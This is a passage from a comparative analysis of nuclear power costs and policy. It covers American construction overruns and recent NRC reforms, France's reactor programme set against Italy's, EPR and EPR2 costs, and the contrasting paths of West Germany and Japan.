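The largest financial failure was at a public agency, so private ownership alone does not explain the industry's problems. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a joint agency of publicly owned utilities in Washington state, began five reactors in the 1970s and finished one. It had no shareholders to satisfy, and it could borrow cheaply because the interest on its bonds was exempt from federal tax. The estimated cost rose from $4.1 billion to over $24 billion, and the electricity demand it had forecast did not appear. In 1983 the state's supreme court ruled that the member utilities had had no authority to guarantee the debt for two of the plants, and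 the agency defaulted on more than $2 billion of bonds.

### How much of the increase came from regulation

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks down the rise in American nuclear construction costs by source. It starts with the overnight costs of 107 plants and finds a learning rate of minus 115%, meaning that cost more than doubled with each doubling of total capacity.

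An average over many designs might hide savings within each one, so the study also looked separately at the four standard reactor designs that each passed 8 gigawatts of capacity in the United States. Industry guidelines predict that costs will fall by 6% with each doubling of capacity beyond that point. Instead, costs rose for all four designs, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest. This is evidence against the view that standardisation alone would have saved the industry, but it is weaker than it looks, because plants with the same reactor could still differ in everything around it, and all of them had to meet changing rules.

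The second step used a government database of detailed costs in 1976 and 1987 for one type of plant, built around a Westinghouse reactor. Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the cost into 61 accounts and calculated how much each contributed to the increase. The reactor model had not changed over the period. *Indirect costs* accounted for 72% of the increase. These include engineering, supervision, administration, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, rather than the materials, equipment and labour that go into the physical plant.

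The database's compilers suggested several causes for the 72% figure, including new regulations, owners' nervous reactions to them, rework, low morale and managers' preoccupation with inspections, but they did not say how much each contributed.

To get closer to the causes, the researchers modelled the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They chose it because it is a large safety structure with a simple shape and publicly available drawings. Their model multiplies the volume of each part by the price of its materials and by the labour needed to install them, so they could change one variable at a time and see how much it added to the cost.

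Between 1976 and 1987 the containment building's dimensions stayed the same, and its cost rose mainly because workers installed steel 40% more slowly and concrete 50% more slowly. The sharpest drop in productivity came between 1979 and 1980, just after Three Mile Island. Productivity fell across American construction, but five to six times faster on nuclear sites. Between 1987 and 2017 the cost rose mainly because of a new design, the Westinghouse AP1000, which cools itself in an emergency by natural air flow between a steel vessel and a separate concrete building. Since the two layers no longer supported each other, each had to be stronger, and the steel became five times as thick.

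The researchers attributed about 30% of the increase in the containment's cost from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff and inspections interfering with work on site, and roughly another 30% to research and development, including the new design. They called most of the rest "worsening despite doing", a decline in performance that no rule had directly required, such as crews waiting for materials that managers had failed to deliver.

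People often quote the 30% as the share of regulation in the cost of American nuclear plants, as the Institute for Progress does for 1976 to 1988. The figure covers four decades and only one building, whose direct costs were 3–4% of the cost of a plant. Even for that building, it is closer to a minimum than a best estimate, because safety was one reason for the new design, and the researchers allow that regulation may also have lowered productivity in indirect ways that they could not separate. The division rests on engineering judgement, checked against patents and journal articles, and other engineers might well have divided it differently. Nobody has a reliable figure for a whole plant. A 1980 study attributed a cost increase of 176% between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s to regulation, but the rules of that period fall outside the years that Eash-Gates and colleagues could model.

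Forsyth and colleagues ask more narrowly which party causes an overrun. They compare two cost models of the same 1,144-megawatt reactor entering service in 1987. The well-run project has an overnight cost of $1.46 billion and takes 72 months, while the one based on typical American experience has an overnight cost of $2.53 billion and takes 98 months. With interest at 4%, the gap is $1.31 billion. In their model, rework accounts for nearly half of the gap and low productivity on site for 30%. They also assign the causes to each party and track who receives the extra money.

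| Party | Share of the cost overrun it caused | Share of the extra money it received | Share of the delay it caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and management firms | 40.6% | 38.2% | 27.8% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26.1% | 30.7% | 19.1% |
| Regulator | 22.2% | 0% | 13.0% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11.2% | 12.9% | 40.1% |
| Lenders and investors | 0% | 18.2% | 0% |

The 22% share of the overrun attributed to the regulator depends heavily on the assumption that the regulator is to blame whenever builders start work from an incomplete design. That assumption fits the 1970s, when rules changed during construction, better than it fits recent projects. The shares also depend on guesses about how competent the firms were. If the subcontractors had medium rather than above-average skill, their share is 38%. Both plants in the comparison opened in 1987 under the same rules, so the overrun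 leaves out any cost those rules added to every plant. The 22% and the containment study's 30% are therefore not estimates of the same thing.

The comparison shows that a well-run project cost 42% less than a typical one in the same year and under the same regulator. Good management saved more than $1 billion per reactor, though it could not bring back the prices of the 1960s.

The model also helps explain why these projects end up in court. Under a fixed-price contract, the modelled subcontractors lose $61 million because of other people's mistakes, which gives them a strong reason to sue. A cost-plus contract removes that reason, but it also leaves the owner as the only party that needs to save money.

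### Vogtle and V.C. Summer

In 1992 Congress replaced the separate permits for building and operating a plant with a single licence, and the NRC began to approve standard designs in advance. No utility applied for the new licence for more than a decade. Nivola took this as a sign that money was a bigger barrier than regulation. In 2005 Congress added tax credits and loan guarantees. Two projects went ahead, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia and V.C. Summer 2 and 3 in South Carolina, each with a pair of AP1000 reactors. Both states allowed the utility to charge customers for financing costs during construction, which New Hampshire had forbidden.

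V.C. Summer's estimated cost rose from $9.8 billion to $25 billion, and its owners abandoned it in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Losses on V.C. Summer and Vogtle drove Westinghouse, then owned by Toshiba, into bankruptcy the same year. Vogtle's owners continued, and its two reactors opened in 2023 and 2024 at a total cost of about $35 billion, compared with a first estimate of $14 billion. That is $15,700 per kilowatt with financing and about $10,800 without.

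Regulation again played a part. In 2009 the NRC required new reactors to withstand the impact of an aircraft, and Westinghouse had to change the AP1000's containment seven years after applying for approval of the design. But the builders caused most of the problems themselves. Pielke summarises an Energy Department review that blamed late and incomplete modules, too little engineering before construction began, an inexperienced workforce, and components that failed their tests at rates of 40–80%. Eash-Gates and colleagues calculated that crews at the two sites installed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry cost guidelines assume, even though Westinghouse had designed the plant in prefabricated modules to save labour on site.

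Before builders had poured the first nuclear-grade concrete at Vogtle, the owners and contractors were also disputing $58 million for excavation and $800 million for delays in regulatory approval.

The second Vogtle reactor cost less than the first. Pielke takes this as proof that Americans can still learn by building, and predicts much steeper savings over ten identical units. The government's energy statisticians are nearly as optimistic, estimating that the next large reactor will cost $7,821 per kilowatt before financing. But a second unit built on the same site by the same crews should cost less anyway, and one pair of reactors is weak evidence of how far costs would fall over ten. The four standard designs of the 1970s became more expensive with repetition, although rules changed far more often then.

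### The restart since 2025

The demand for new power plants that disappeared in 1974 has returned. Data centres use about 4.4% of American electricity and may use 12% by 2028, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025). In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power and set a goal of quadrupling nuclear output within twenty-five years. That October, Reuters reported an $80 billion government deal for new plants.

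Technology companies have signed very different kinds of contracts for nuclear power. Some buy power from plants that already run. Amazon has agreed to take 1,920 megawatts from Talen Energy's Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania until 2042. It planned to connect its data centre directly to the plant, but after opposition it had to take the power through the public grid. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019, so that the owner could afford to reopen it. Contracts for new reactors are less firm. Oklo, a start-up, has a non-binding agreement with the data-centre company Switch for 12 gigawatts by 2044.

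A long contract with a rich buyer protects a plant's owner from a fall in electricity prices after the plant opens, but not from construction risk unless the buyer also agrees to pay for overruns. Technology companies want power within two to five years. The Carnegie Endowment's article warns that if reactors come late, these companies could lose interest and leave unfinished plants behind, much as utilities did in the 1970s.

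The government has concentrated on the regulator. Order 14300, issued in May 2025, told the NRC to rewrite its regulations wholesale, with proposals due in nine months and final rules in eighteen, by 23 November 2026. The NRC first made its mandatory licensing hearings more flexible, from May 2026. Its first major change to reactor rules under the order came on 22 October and lets companies support a licence application with data from reactors tested by the Energy Department or the Department of War, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The company must still show that its commercial plant meets the NRC's requirements.

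A week later the NRC overhauled *contested hearings*, in which opponents can challenge an application. These hearings often took years, but they will now start while NRC staff are still reviewing the application, and the agency aims to finish most in about a year, as Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports. In November the NRC narrowed the work of its independent committee of reactor-safety experts to new designs and other significant safety questions.

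The most disputed proposal, which the NRC issued on 1 July 2026, would drop the principle that radiation doses must be kept "as low as reasonably achievable", known as ALARA. For fifty years, anyone who handles radioactive material in the United States has had to follow this principle as well as keep doses below fixed limits. The limits would remain, but instead of always looking for further reductions, plants would take specific steps that become stricter as doses approach the limit.

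Supporters and critics disagree mostly about what would happen in the space below the limits. An industry consultant whom McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, interviewed calls ALARA a "moving target" for regulation. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects little change at existing plants and more benefit for companies designing small ones. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, replies that ALARA already allows trade-offs against cost and needs improvement rather than abolition. Lyman also objects to a related change that would raise the standard for radioactive emissions from 10 to 25 millirem a year for a person living at the plant's boundary. (A chest X-ray gives about 10, and the overall public limit is 100.)

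Kathryn Higley, who heads the national council on radiation protection, sees merit in both positions. A worker in a full protective suit may avoid a tiny dose but suffer heat stress. But the American limit for workers is 5,000 millirem a year, while the international commission on radiation protection recommends an average of 2,000. The NRC once declined to adopt that figure because actual doses were already lower and ALARA would help keep them low.

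Other objections concern the purpose of the changes. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that society accepts radiation risk in return for a benefit, and that powering AI models does not benefit the public clearly enough to justify more risk. They add that large reactors usually take ten to twenty years to develop, so loosening the rules cannot deliver power as soon as AI companies want it. The first argument depends on what one thinks AI is worth. The second holds for new large reactors but not for reopening old plants.

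Congress created the NRC because the AEC had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Just Security's *Nuclear-Powered AI* argues that moving licensing powers to the Energy Department, which promotes reactors, could bring that conflict back. It also warns of a gap in the law on accidents. If a contractor runs a small reactor under an Energy Department licence on land rented by a technology company, the federal scheme covers the contractor but not the technology company, and courts would have to settle the company's share of the damage afterwards.

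The American cost record only partly supports the reformers' case. Faster hearings would shorten the wait before construction, and fixed requirements would remove one cause of rework. Neither would supply finished designs, experienced crews or reliable suppliers, and the lack of these was a larger problem at Vogtle. Rapid reform also carries the risk that a future government will tighten the rules again while the first new plants are half built. In the 1970s, the rules that hurt builders most were the ones that changed during construction.

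## France, with Italy as a contrast

France bought Westinghouse reactors in the same decade as American utilities did, and its planners also badly overestimated electricity demand, but France kept building. Between 1977 and 1993 the state utility, Électricité de France (EDF), connected 54 light-water reactors to the grid, and it added four more by the end of 1999. Together they supplied close to 80% of the country's electricity. Italy, a democracy of similar size that was also poor in fuel, had opened three nuclear plants by 1965, but nuclear power never supplied more than about 5% of its electricity.

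### From a French design to an American one

France's first power reactors used natural uranium as fuel, graphite as the moderator and gas as the coolant. The Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), the state's nuclear research body, had developed them alongside reactors that made plutonium for the military. EDF, the state electricity company, preferred the larger American light-water reactors. Grubler (2009) describes in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* how the two argued over the choice in the PEON planning commission. Buying an American design was politically difficult while Charles de Gaulle was president. He resigned in 1969, and France abandoned the gas-graphite design in 1970.

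That decision is evidence against the idea that early technology choices bind a country permanently. By then France had spent more than 100 billion francs in 1998 prices, or about $20 billion, on nuclear research. But EDF had only three commercial-size gas-graphite reactors, totaling 1.2 gigawatts, so little of the electricity system depended on the old design, and switching cost far less than it would have after fifty reactors.

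EDF first ordered reactors from two competing suppliers, one licensed by Westinghouse and the other by General Electric. In 1975 it settled on the Westinghouse pressurised-water design. Framatome, which held that licence, became the country's only reactor vendor.

### The Messmer plan

The officials who ran French energy policy wanted a large nuclear programme before the 1973 oil crisis, which gave them the political backing for it. In March 1974 the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced that EDF would order about 13 gigawatts of reactors within two years. Parliament did not vote on the plan. By the late 1970s EDF was ordering five or six reactors a year.

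EDF ordered its reactors in batches of one design. The first 34 each had a capacity of about 900 megawatts and differed mainly in their cooling systems. Marcel Boiteux, who ran EDF for much of this period, later said that when an engineer suggested an improvement, the answer was "this will be for the next series, but right now, we change nothing". EDF also managed design and construction itself, with thousands of its own engineers, whereas most American utilities hired outside firms.

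EDF also added safety improvements to new series, whereas American builders had to retrofit them. French reactors took 76 months to build on average, compared with 108 months for a large American sample.

Few outsiders could interfere with the nuclear programme. The senior people at the ministry, EDF and the CEA came largely from the same elite engineering schools and moved between the three organisations. Grubler found no documented case of safety regulators acting against them between 1970 and 1999. That kept the rules stable, but nobody independent checked the engineers' judgement, and France had no independent nuclear regulator until 2006. Public opposition grew between 1975 and 1977, then subsided after some demonstrations turned violent and protesters saw that they were not changing anything.

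François Mitterrand's election as president in 1981 was the best chance to change course. He had campaigned for a pause in new orders, a national debate and a referendum. Parliament debated for two days, and there was no referendum. The government cut the orders planned for 1982 and 1983 from nine reactors to six.

### Too much electricity

In 1973 the PEON commission forecast that France would use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used 430. American utilities that had also overestimated demand cancelled their reactors, while EDF finished its own and looked for ways to use the surplus. It exported about 77 terawatt-hours a year, a fifth of its nuclear output, and promoted electric heating, which builders put into two-thirds of new homes. It also adapted its reactors to vary their output with demand, which kept the system stable but left expensive plants running below capacity.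 French reactors averaged a lifetime operating factor of 77%, compared with 86.5% in Switzerland, where reactors run at full power.

Slower demand growth can't be the whole reason American orders collapsed in 1974, since France had it too. It did stop French orders, but about ten years later. EDF cut back to roughly two reactors a year and ordered only two more after 1986.

French electricity customers paid for the excess capacity, an expense that no estimate of construction cost per kilowatt includes. EDF's debt passed 100 billion francs around 1980, close to twice its annual revenue, and reached about 230 billion by the end of the decade. The Public Service Company of New Hampshire went bankrupt over a single plant, but EDF was state-owned and had a near-monopoly, so lenders had little reason to fear that it would default.

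The same institutions could persist with a bad idea. In the early 1970s planners expected fast breeder reactors, which can produce more fuel than they use, to replace light-water reactors. France ordered a full-size breeder, Superphénix, in 1973. A large leak of its sodium coolant in 1987 led to years of repairs and inquiries. The reactor shut down for good at the end of 1996, and the government abandoned it the next year.

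### Italy before and after its referendum

Italy held a referendum on nuclear power in November 1987, eighteen months after the Chernobyl disaster, and closed its last reactors in 1990. But Italy was not on anything like the French path even before the vote, so the vote does not explain the difference between the two countries.

Italy's first three plants were of three different types: a British gas-cooled reactor at Latina, a General Electric boiling-water reactor on the Garigliano river and a Westinghouse pressurised-water reactor at Trino. This gave Italian engineers broad experience, but not the experience of building one design repeatedly. In 1964 prosecutors charged Felice Ippolito, the head of the national nuclear agency and the programme's most forceful advocate, over the running of the agency. Over the next twenty years Italy finished one more plant, at Caorso. By the time Italians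 voted on nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, EDF had about forty light-water reactors in France.

Italy nationalised its electricity industry in 1962 and, like France, had one dominant state utility, so state ownership does not explain the difference between the two countries. Unlike France, Italy had no weapons programme, and so no equivalent of the CEA, with its large budget and influence in government. The Italian government also could not easily impose a nuclear site on a region that did not want one.

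The referendum was partly about that power. One question concerned the state's right to choose a site when local authorities refused to agree to one, another concerned payments to towns that accepted a plant, and the third concerned whether the state utility could take part in nuclear projects abroad. More than 70% voted for repeal on each question. The government then went further than the questions required, closing the working plants, which voters had not been asked about, and halting two reactors under construction at Montalto di Castro.

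Italy lost a few per cent of its electricity by giving up nuclear power. France would have had to replace most of its supply, so voters in a French referendum in 1987 would have faced a very different choice, even if they had feared Chernobyl as much as Italians did. Italy's nuclear programme had stalled long before the accident, and its own referendum that year made a recovery much less likely.

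In *Same events, different trajectories*, Dei, Locatelli and colleagues compare France, Italy, Britain and Germany and reach a similar conclusion, that a country's response to an accident abroad depends mainly on the state of its nuclear industry beforehand. They coded 266 documents by theme and checked the results in two workshops with nuclear experts. Their conclusion seems right for Italy, but their method can't test it. They already knew how each country's nuclear program had turned out when they identified the factors, and four countries are too few to separate one factor from another.

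Italians voted against nuclear power again in a second referendum in June 2011. Organisers had planned it before the Fukushima accident that March, but the accident revived public fear. In early 2025 the government adopted an enabling law to prepare rules for small and advanced reactors. Italy still has no site for its nuclear waste.

France's reactors replaced oil in power stations, but not in cars and lorries. In 2007 France used 1.5 tonnes of oil per person and Italy 1.3, according to figures Grubler cites. Supporters of the French programme nevertheless often say that it freed the country from imported oil.

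### How much did French costs rise?

For most of the programme's life, EDF treated its actual construction costs as an industrial secret. The first detailed figures appeared in a government-commissioned study in 2000. *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) used them to show that the cost per kilowatt, after inflation, more than tripled between the first and last generations of reactors. The paper made this result widely known. If costs tripled even in France, which had one buyer, standard designs and stable rules, rising costs might be inherent in nuclear power.

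Grubler did not have the cost of each reactor, however. He estimated it from EDF's yearly investment totals, which meant deciding how much of each year's spending to assign to each plant.

In 2012 the Cour des comptes, the state audit office, published the construction costs of all 58 reactors. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) compared these with Grubler's figures, which matched well for the early reactors but were much too high for the last ones. The audited cost per kilowatt rose about 1.5 times between the first and last units, compared with about 3.5 times in Grubler's figures. The most likely reason for the error is that EDF was building only a few reactors in the 1990s, and building them slowly, so any spending assigned to the wrong place made a big difference to the calculated cost of each.

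The ratio of 1.5 also depends on which plants are compared. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque compare Fessenheim, at €836 per kilowatt in 2010 euros, with Civaux, at €1,251. Chooz, which has the same type of reactor as Civaux and opened slightly earlier, cost €1,635, almost twice as much as Fessenheim. Averaging over each series makes the comparison less sensitive to the choice of plant. The costs below are averages of the audited figures for each pair of reactors, and the building times are Grubler's.

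| Series | Reactors | Size (MW) | Built | Average building time (months) | Average overnight cost per kW | Cheapest and dearest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 900 | 1971–1979 | 63 | €870 | €840–900 |
| CP1 | 18 | 900 | 1974–1985 | 65 | €1,070 | €820–1,250 |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 | 1976–1987 | 67 | €1,120 | €980–1,250 |
| P4 | 8 | 1,300 | 1977–1986 | 78 | €1,280 | €1,130–1,530 |
| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 | 1979–1993 | 90 | €1,220 | €1,080–1,360 |
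| N4 | 4 | 1,450 | 1984–1999 | 126 | €1,440 | €1,250–1,640 |

On this measure, costs rose 65% from the first series to the last. But the last series also took twice as long to build, so with interest at 8%, the cost on opening day would have slightly more than doubled. That is still far below the American increase in overnight cost, which Escobar Rangel and Lévêque put at sevenfold.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also tried to find the cause. EDF built bigger reactors as it gained experience, and bigger reactors took longer to build, so size, experience and building time all rose together. An ordinary regression could not reliably estimate the separate effect of each, so they used principal component regression. This method combines variables that move together into a few composite ones, estimates how those affect cost, and then uses the results to calculate the effect of each original variable.

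They found that larger reactors cost more per kilowatt. Each reactor of any kind that EDF had already completed was associated with a cost about 1.2% higher. Each earlier reactor of the same size lowered the cost by about 0.5%, and each of exactly the same type lowered it by another 0.6%. They take this as evidence that standardisation saves money. But one more reactor of the same type adds one to all three counts, so the effects almost cancel out. Taken at face value, the estimates mean that repeating a design kept costs roughly constant, while moving to a new design raised them.

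Costs vary too much between individual plants for such small effects to be certain. CP1 reactors at Gravelines cost about €820 per kilowatt, while CP1 reactors that opened at Tricastin a year later cost €1,250. The clearest saving came at the start of the larger designs, P4, P'4 and N4. The second pair of reactors of each design cost 20–24% less than the first, and after that costs levelled off or rose.

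Both studies put much of the blame on EDF's design changes. EDF moved to 1,300 megawatts because it expected larger reactors to be cheaper per kilowatt, but longer and more complex construction cancelled out the savings. The CEA and industry also wanted a reactor free of Westinghouse's licence, which led to the N4. Its cooling pipes had a design flaw that caused a large leak in 1998, and its digital control system also caused trouble.

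Design may not be the only cause, because EDF was also running out of orders. It stretched out construction of the later plants to keep workers employed and preserve their skills, which probably raised costs for P'4 and N4 whatever their design. No one has separated the two effects, and four N4 reactors are too few to do so. The audited figures weaken Grubler's broader claim, since a 65% rise over almost thirty years, with safer reactors at the end, is weak evidence that cost escalation is unavoidable. But they don't show that France's costs fell as its programme grew.

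### Flamanville 3

After the N4 reactors, French builders had no new reactor to build in France until December 2007, when EDF began Flamanville 3 in Normandy. It is an EPR, a 1,600-megawatt pressurised-water reactor that Framatome developed with the German company Siemens. EDF planned to connect it to the grid in mid-2012 but did not do so until 21 December 2024.

EDF's original budget for Flamanville 3 in 2006 was €3.3 billion. The Cour des comptes' *La filière EPR* (2025) puts the total cost at €23.7 billion, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the second includes interest, the owner's other costs and eight more years of inflation. EDF's table of revisions, in 2015 euros, shows construction cost rising fourfold, from €3.3 billion to €13.2 billion. The final figure is more than €8,000 per kilowatt, over five times the average for the N4 series.

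The auditors calculated that, if the plant runs at 85% of capacity, EDF would have to sell its electricity for €122 per megawatt-hour to earn a 4% return after inflation. They think 75% is more realistic, which raises the price to €138. EDF refused to give its own estimate of the plant's return. It told the auditors that the project was mainly meant to preserve French nuclear skills and prepare the EPR for wider use.

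In 2020 the auditors blamed unrealistic initial estimates, poor project monitoring by EDF and lax supervision by the government, which had been slow to notice that the industry was losing its technical skills and habits of quality control. Problems on site were consistent with that loss. In 2008 the regulator stopped work for several weeks over the quality of concrete, steel reinforcement and welding. In 2019 EDF accepted that it had to redo faulty welds on the main steam pipes, which added €1.5 billion and three years.

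Still, Flamanville 3 is an imperfect test of what a long pause does to skill. The decline began before the pause, since the N4 reactors were already slow to build and troubled. The EPR was also a new and complicated design. Two EPRs at Taishan in China, which was building reactors continuously, opened five years late and 60% over budget. If overruns of roughly that size are typical of the EPR even for an experienced industry, the design explains a good part of Flamanville's delay but only a small part of its extra cost. Lost skill probably explains much of the rest, along with tougher regulation and an unrealistic original budget. EDF's two EPRs at Hinkley Point C in Britain are also late and over budget.

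### The EPR2 programme

In February 2022 President Emmanuel Macron proposed six new reactors, with eight more as an option. They will use the EPR2, a simplified EPR that EDF intends to build in identical pairs with more factory-made parts. The first pair will be built at Penly in Normandy, followed by pairs at Gravelines and Bugey.

The estimated cost of the EPR2 programme has risen by 41%, and EDF has not yet poured concrete for any reactor building. In 2020 euros and without interest, the estimate was €51.7 billion in 2022, €67.4 billion in 2023 and €72.8 billion in December 2025. In November 2026 the auditors put it at €84 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Low electricity prices could impact EPR2 programme funding, auditor warns* (2026). That figure is in 2025 euros, so most or all of the latest increase is inflation.

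Financing matters at least as much. In 2022 the government estimated that electricity from the six reactors would cost about €40 per megawatt-hour if the cost of capital were 1%, €60 at 4% and €100 at 7%. The state has therefore agreed to lend 60% of the money at a subsidised rate, from a fund that holds households' savings deposits. It will also sign a *contract for difference*, under which the state pays EDF whenever the market price falls below an agreed level. That level will be no more than €100 per megawatt-hour in 2024 euros.

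The contract pays nothing until the first reactor runs, in 2038 at the earliest. Until then, EDF must fund its share mostly by selling electricity from its existing reactors. The auditors warn that if market prices stay below €70 per megawatt-hour, EDF may need more help. If the state provided that help by giving up its EDF dividends, it could lose as much as €65 billion by 2040.

Unlike Messmer's government, Macron's needs permission from Brussels, because European Union law restricts state aid. The European Commission opened an in-depth investigation in April 2026. According to La Lettre's *Les négos sous tension d'EDF avec Bruxelles sur le financement des EPR2* (2026), the Commission asked for more power lines to neighbouring countries and for guarantees that EDF would sell part of the output to other companies. World Nuclear News' *France launches second phase of EPR2 programme* (2026)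 reports that the two sides had an agreement in principle by 8 December and expect to formalise it in early 2027.

On the same day, the government published the decree authorising the two reactors at Penly, where more than 1,500 people already work on site, according to InfoNormandie's *Nucléaire : feu vert pour la construction des deux réacteurs EPR2 à Penly* (2026). EDF's board is due to make its final investment decision by the end of December. In 2025 the auditors advised against any decision until EDF had secured the financing and made enough progress on the detailed design. The financing is now nearly in place, and the government's nuclear office considers the programme ready for construction.

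EDF is counting on its new reactors getting cheaper as it gains experience. Its 2023 estimate was €23.6 billion for the pair at Penly, €18.1 billion for Gravelines and €16.9 billion for Bugey, so the second pair would cost 23% less than the first. EDF achieved almost exactly that saving between Chooz and Civaux. But EDF also assumes it will build the later pairs faster than any EPR so far, and the government's nuclear office called that ambitious. The industry will have to hire about 100,000 people by 2033 to do the work.

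Macron has also launched the second phase, with eight more reactors at Chinon, Nogent-sur-Seine, Le Blayais and Creys-Mépieu, the site of Superphénix. The government wants EDF to aim for costs 20–30% lower and will decide on them in 2030, taking into account the savings from series construction and France's electricity use. By then EDF will have been building at Penly for about three years but will not have finished any EPR2s.

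## West Germany and Japan: a similar start and different endings

West Germany and Japan are a closer match than France and Italy, because their nuclear programmes ran in parallel for about twenty years. Both rebuilt their industry after the Second World War, had almost no oil or gas of their own, relied mainly on American reactor designs, and built reactors faster after the 1973 oil crisis. In the 1990s nuclear power supplied 29% of Germany's electricity at its peak and 27% of Japan's. Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2017) chose the two countries for *Comparing electricity transitions* because they had been so alike.

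### Wyhl, the courts and the Konvoi plants

In 1973 the government of Baden-Württemberg, a state in the south-west, chose the village of Wyhl on the Rhine for a new reactor. Local winegrowers feared that steam from the cooling towers would block the sun and spoil their grapes. Builders started work on 17 February 1975, and protesters occupied the site the next day. Police removed them after two days, but on 23 February about 28,000 people retook the site, and some stayed into the autumn. American opponents of the Seabrook plant used Wyhl as a model two years later.

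The opponents also went to court. German states licensed a reactor through a series of partial permits, and residents could challenge each one before administrative judges, who were willing to rule on engineering. In 1977 a court in Freiburg revoked the Wyhl permit because the design had no barrier that could contain a bursting pressure vessel. A higher court overturned the ruling in 1982, but protest and litigation had held up the project for seven years. Weak demand then ended it. In 1983 the state's premier, Lothar Späth, announced that the region would not need the plant before 1993, and it was never built.

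In 1988 a federal court voided the permit of the reactor at Mülheim-Kärlich, further down the Rhine, because the authorities had not properly considered earthquakes. The plant had been on the grid for less than three years.

Still, most German projects went ahead. Protest peaked in the 1970s, before the country had built most of its reactors, which is one reason Cherp and colleagues doubt that protest decided the outcome.

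The industry responded to its delays with the *Konvoi*, a series of three nearly identical pressurised-water plants built by Kraftwerk Union, a Siemens subsidiary. Authorities in three different states agreed to share documents for the parts the plants had in common, to avoid reviewing the same design three times. Builders started Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2 in 1982 and connected them to the grid between January 1988 and January 1989, after 64 to 74 months. French builders took 78 to 90 months on average for reactors of similar size. The Konvoi plants were the last that West Germany opened, so the country stopped building reactors just when its builders had become good at it. Germany closed them some thirty-five years later, after all its other nuclear plants.

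### How Japan paid for reactors and found sites

Nine regional companies, each a monopoly in its own area, supplied nearly all of Japan's electricity, so customers could not switch suppliers if prices rose. The government let the companies charge prices that covered their costs plus a set return on their assets. Building a reactor therefore raised a company's permitted profit, as it did for American utilities before the prudence reviews of the 1980s. This arrangement kept the cost of capital low without the state ownership used in France.

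Finding sites was harder. Three laws passed in 1974 taxed utilities' electricity sales to fund grants for areas that accepted power stations, with the largest grants for nuclear plants. According to Cherp and colleagues, spending on siting rose from about ¥10 billion a year in the mid-1970s to ¥120–180 billion in the 1990s and 2000s, and most of it went to the host communities.

The grants were largest during construction and shrank afterwards, while property tax income fell as the plant aged, so a town that depended on the money had a reason to ask for another reactor. Futaba, one of the two towns hosting the Fukushima Daiichi plant, did so in 1991. The arrangement also concentrated reactors on a few sites. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built six at Fukushima Daiichi and seven at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, on the opposite coast.

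Japan had plenty of opposition too. Cherp and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Aldrich's finding that protest prevented more than half of the country's planned reactors. Residents of the town of Maki voted against a plant in 1996, and the utility gave it up seven years later. But even when opponents blocked one site, utilities could still add reactors in towns that already relied on them. Japanese judges also deferred to the government's experts far more than German judges did. Before 2011, residents won two lawsuits against reactors in the lower courts, but higher courts reversed both.

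### Demand and energy security in the 1990s

In 1970 the two countries used similar amounts of electricity. By 2010 Japan used almost 80% more. Nearly all the difference came from homes, shops, offices and public services, not from factories. In the 1970s Japanese people used less energy in buildings than people in any other G7 country, and as they caught up, the energy they added was mostly electricity. Germans already used a lot of energy in buildings and heated largely with gas. German electricity demand levelled off in the 1990s, while Japanese demand kept rising even though the economy was growing slowly.

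Japan also had more reason to worry about its energy supply. Germany could fall back on its own coal, and its grid was connected to its neighbours'. Japan had little coal left worth mining and no connection to any other country's grid, and its own ten regional grids were largely isolated from one another. Cherp and colleagues count nuclear power as a domestic source, although both countries imported their uranium. On that definition, it made up three-quarters of Japan's domestic electricity supply and about half of Germany's. From the 1990s, Japan also had to compete for oil, coal and gas with a fast-growing China.

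The table sets out the main differences, using figures from Cherp and colleagues.

| | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Share of electricity from domestic sources | 75–90% | 20–45% |
| Coal-mining jobs, early 2000s | about 70,000 | about 1,300 |
| Reactors connected in the 1990s | 0 | 15 |
| Reactors connected in the 2000s | 0 | 5 |
| Nuclear output in 2010 | 141 TWh (23%) | 288 TWh (26%) |
| Nuclear output for 2030 under plans of 2010 | 84 TWh (17%) | 537 TWh (53%) |
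| Nuclear output for 2030 under plans after Fukushima | 0 | 213–234 TWh (20–22%) |

This is a convincing account of why Japan kept building in the 1990s and Germany did not, and it fits a wider pattern. *Failing the formative phase* (Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell, 2021) found that growth in demand and dependence on imports help explain which of 79 countries built a first reactor. Japan had few low-carbon alternatives at the time. Even if it had matched Germany's success with wind power, wind would have covered only about 5% of the decade's growth in demand.

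But Japanese utilities probably created part of the growth in demand that justified new reactors, because, like EDF, they encouraged customers to heat and cook with electricity. Japan could also have burned more imported coal and gas, which it used in large quantities anyway. Rising demand and a shortage of fuel gave Japan a strong reason to build power plants, but its choice of reactors also depended on the guaranteed prices, the grants and a government that wanted them.

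### The German phase-out law

Flat demand explains why a country stops ordering reactors, but not why it closes working ones, whose main cost it has already paid. Utilities in France and the United States also stopped ordering reactors when demand fell short of their expectations, but both countries still run large fleets.

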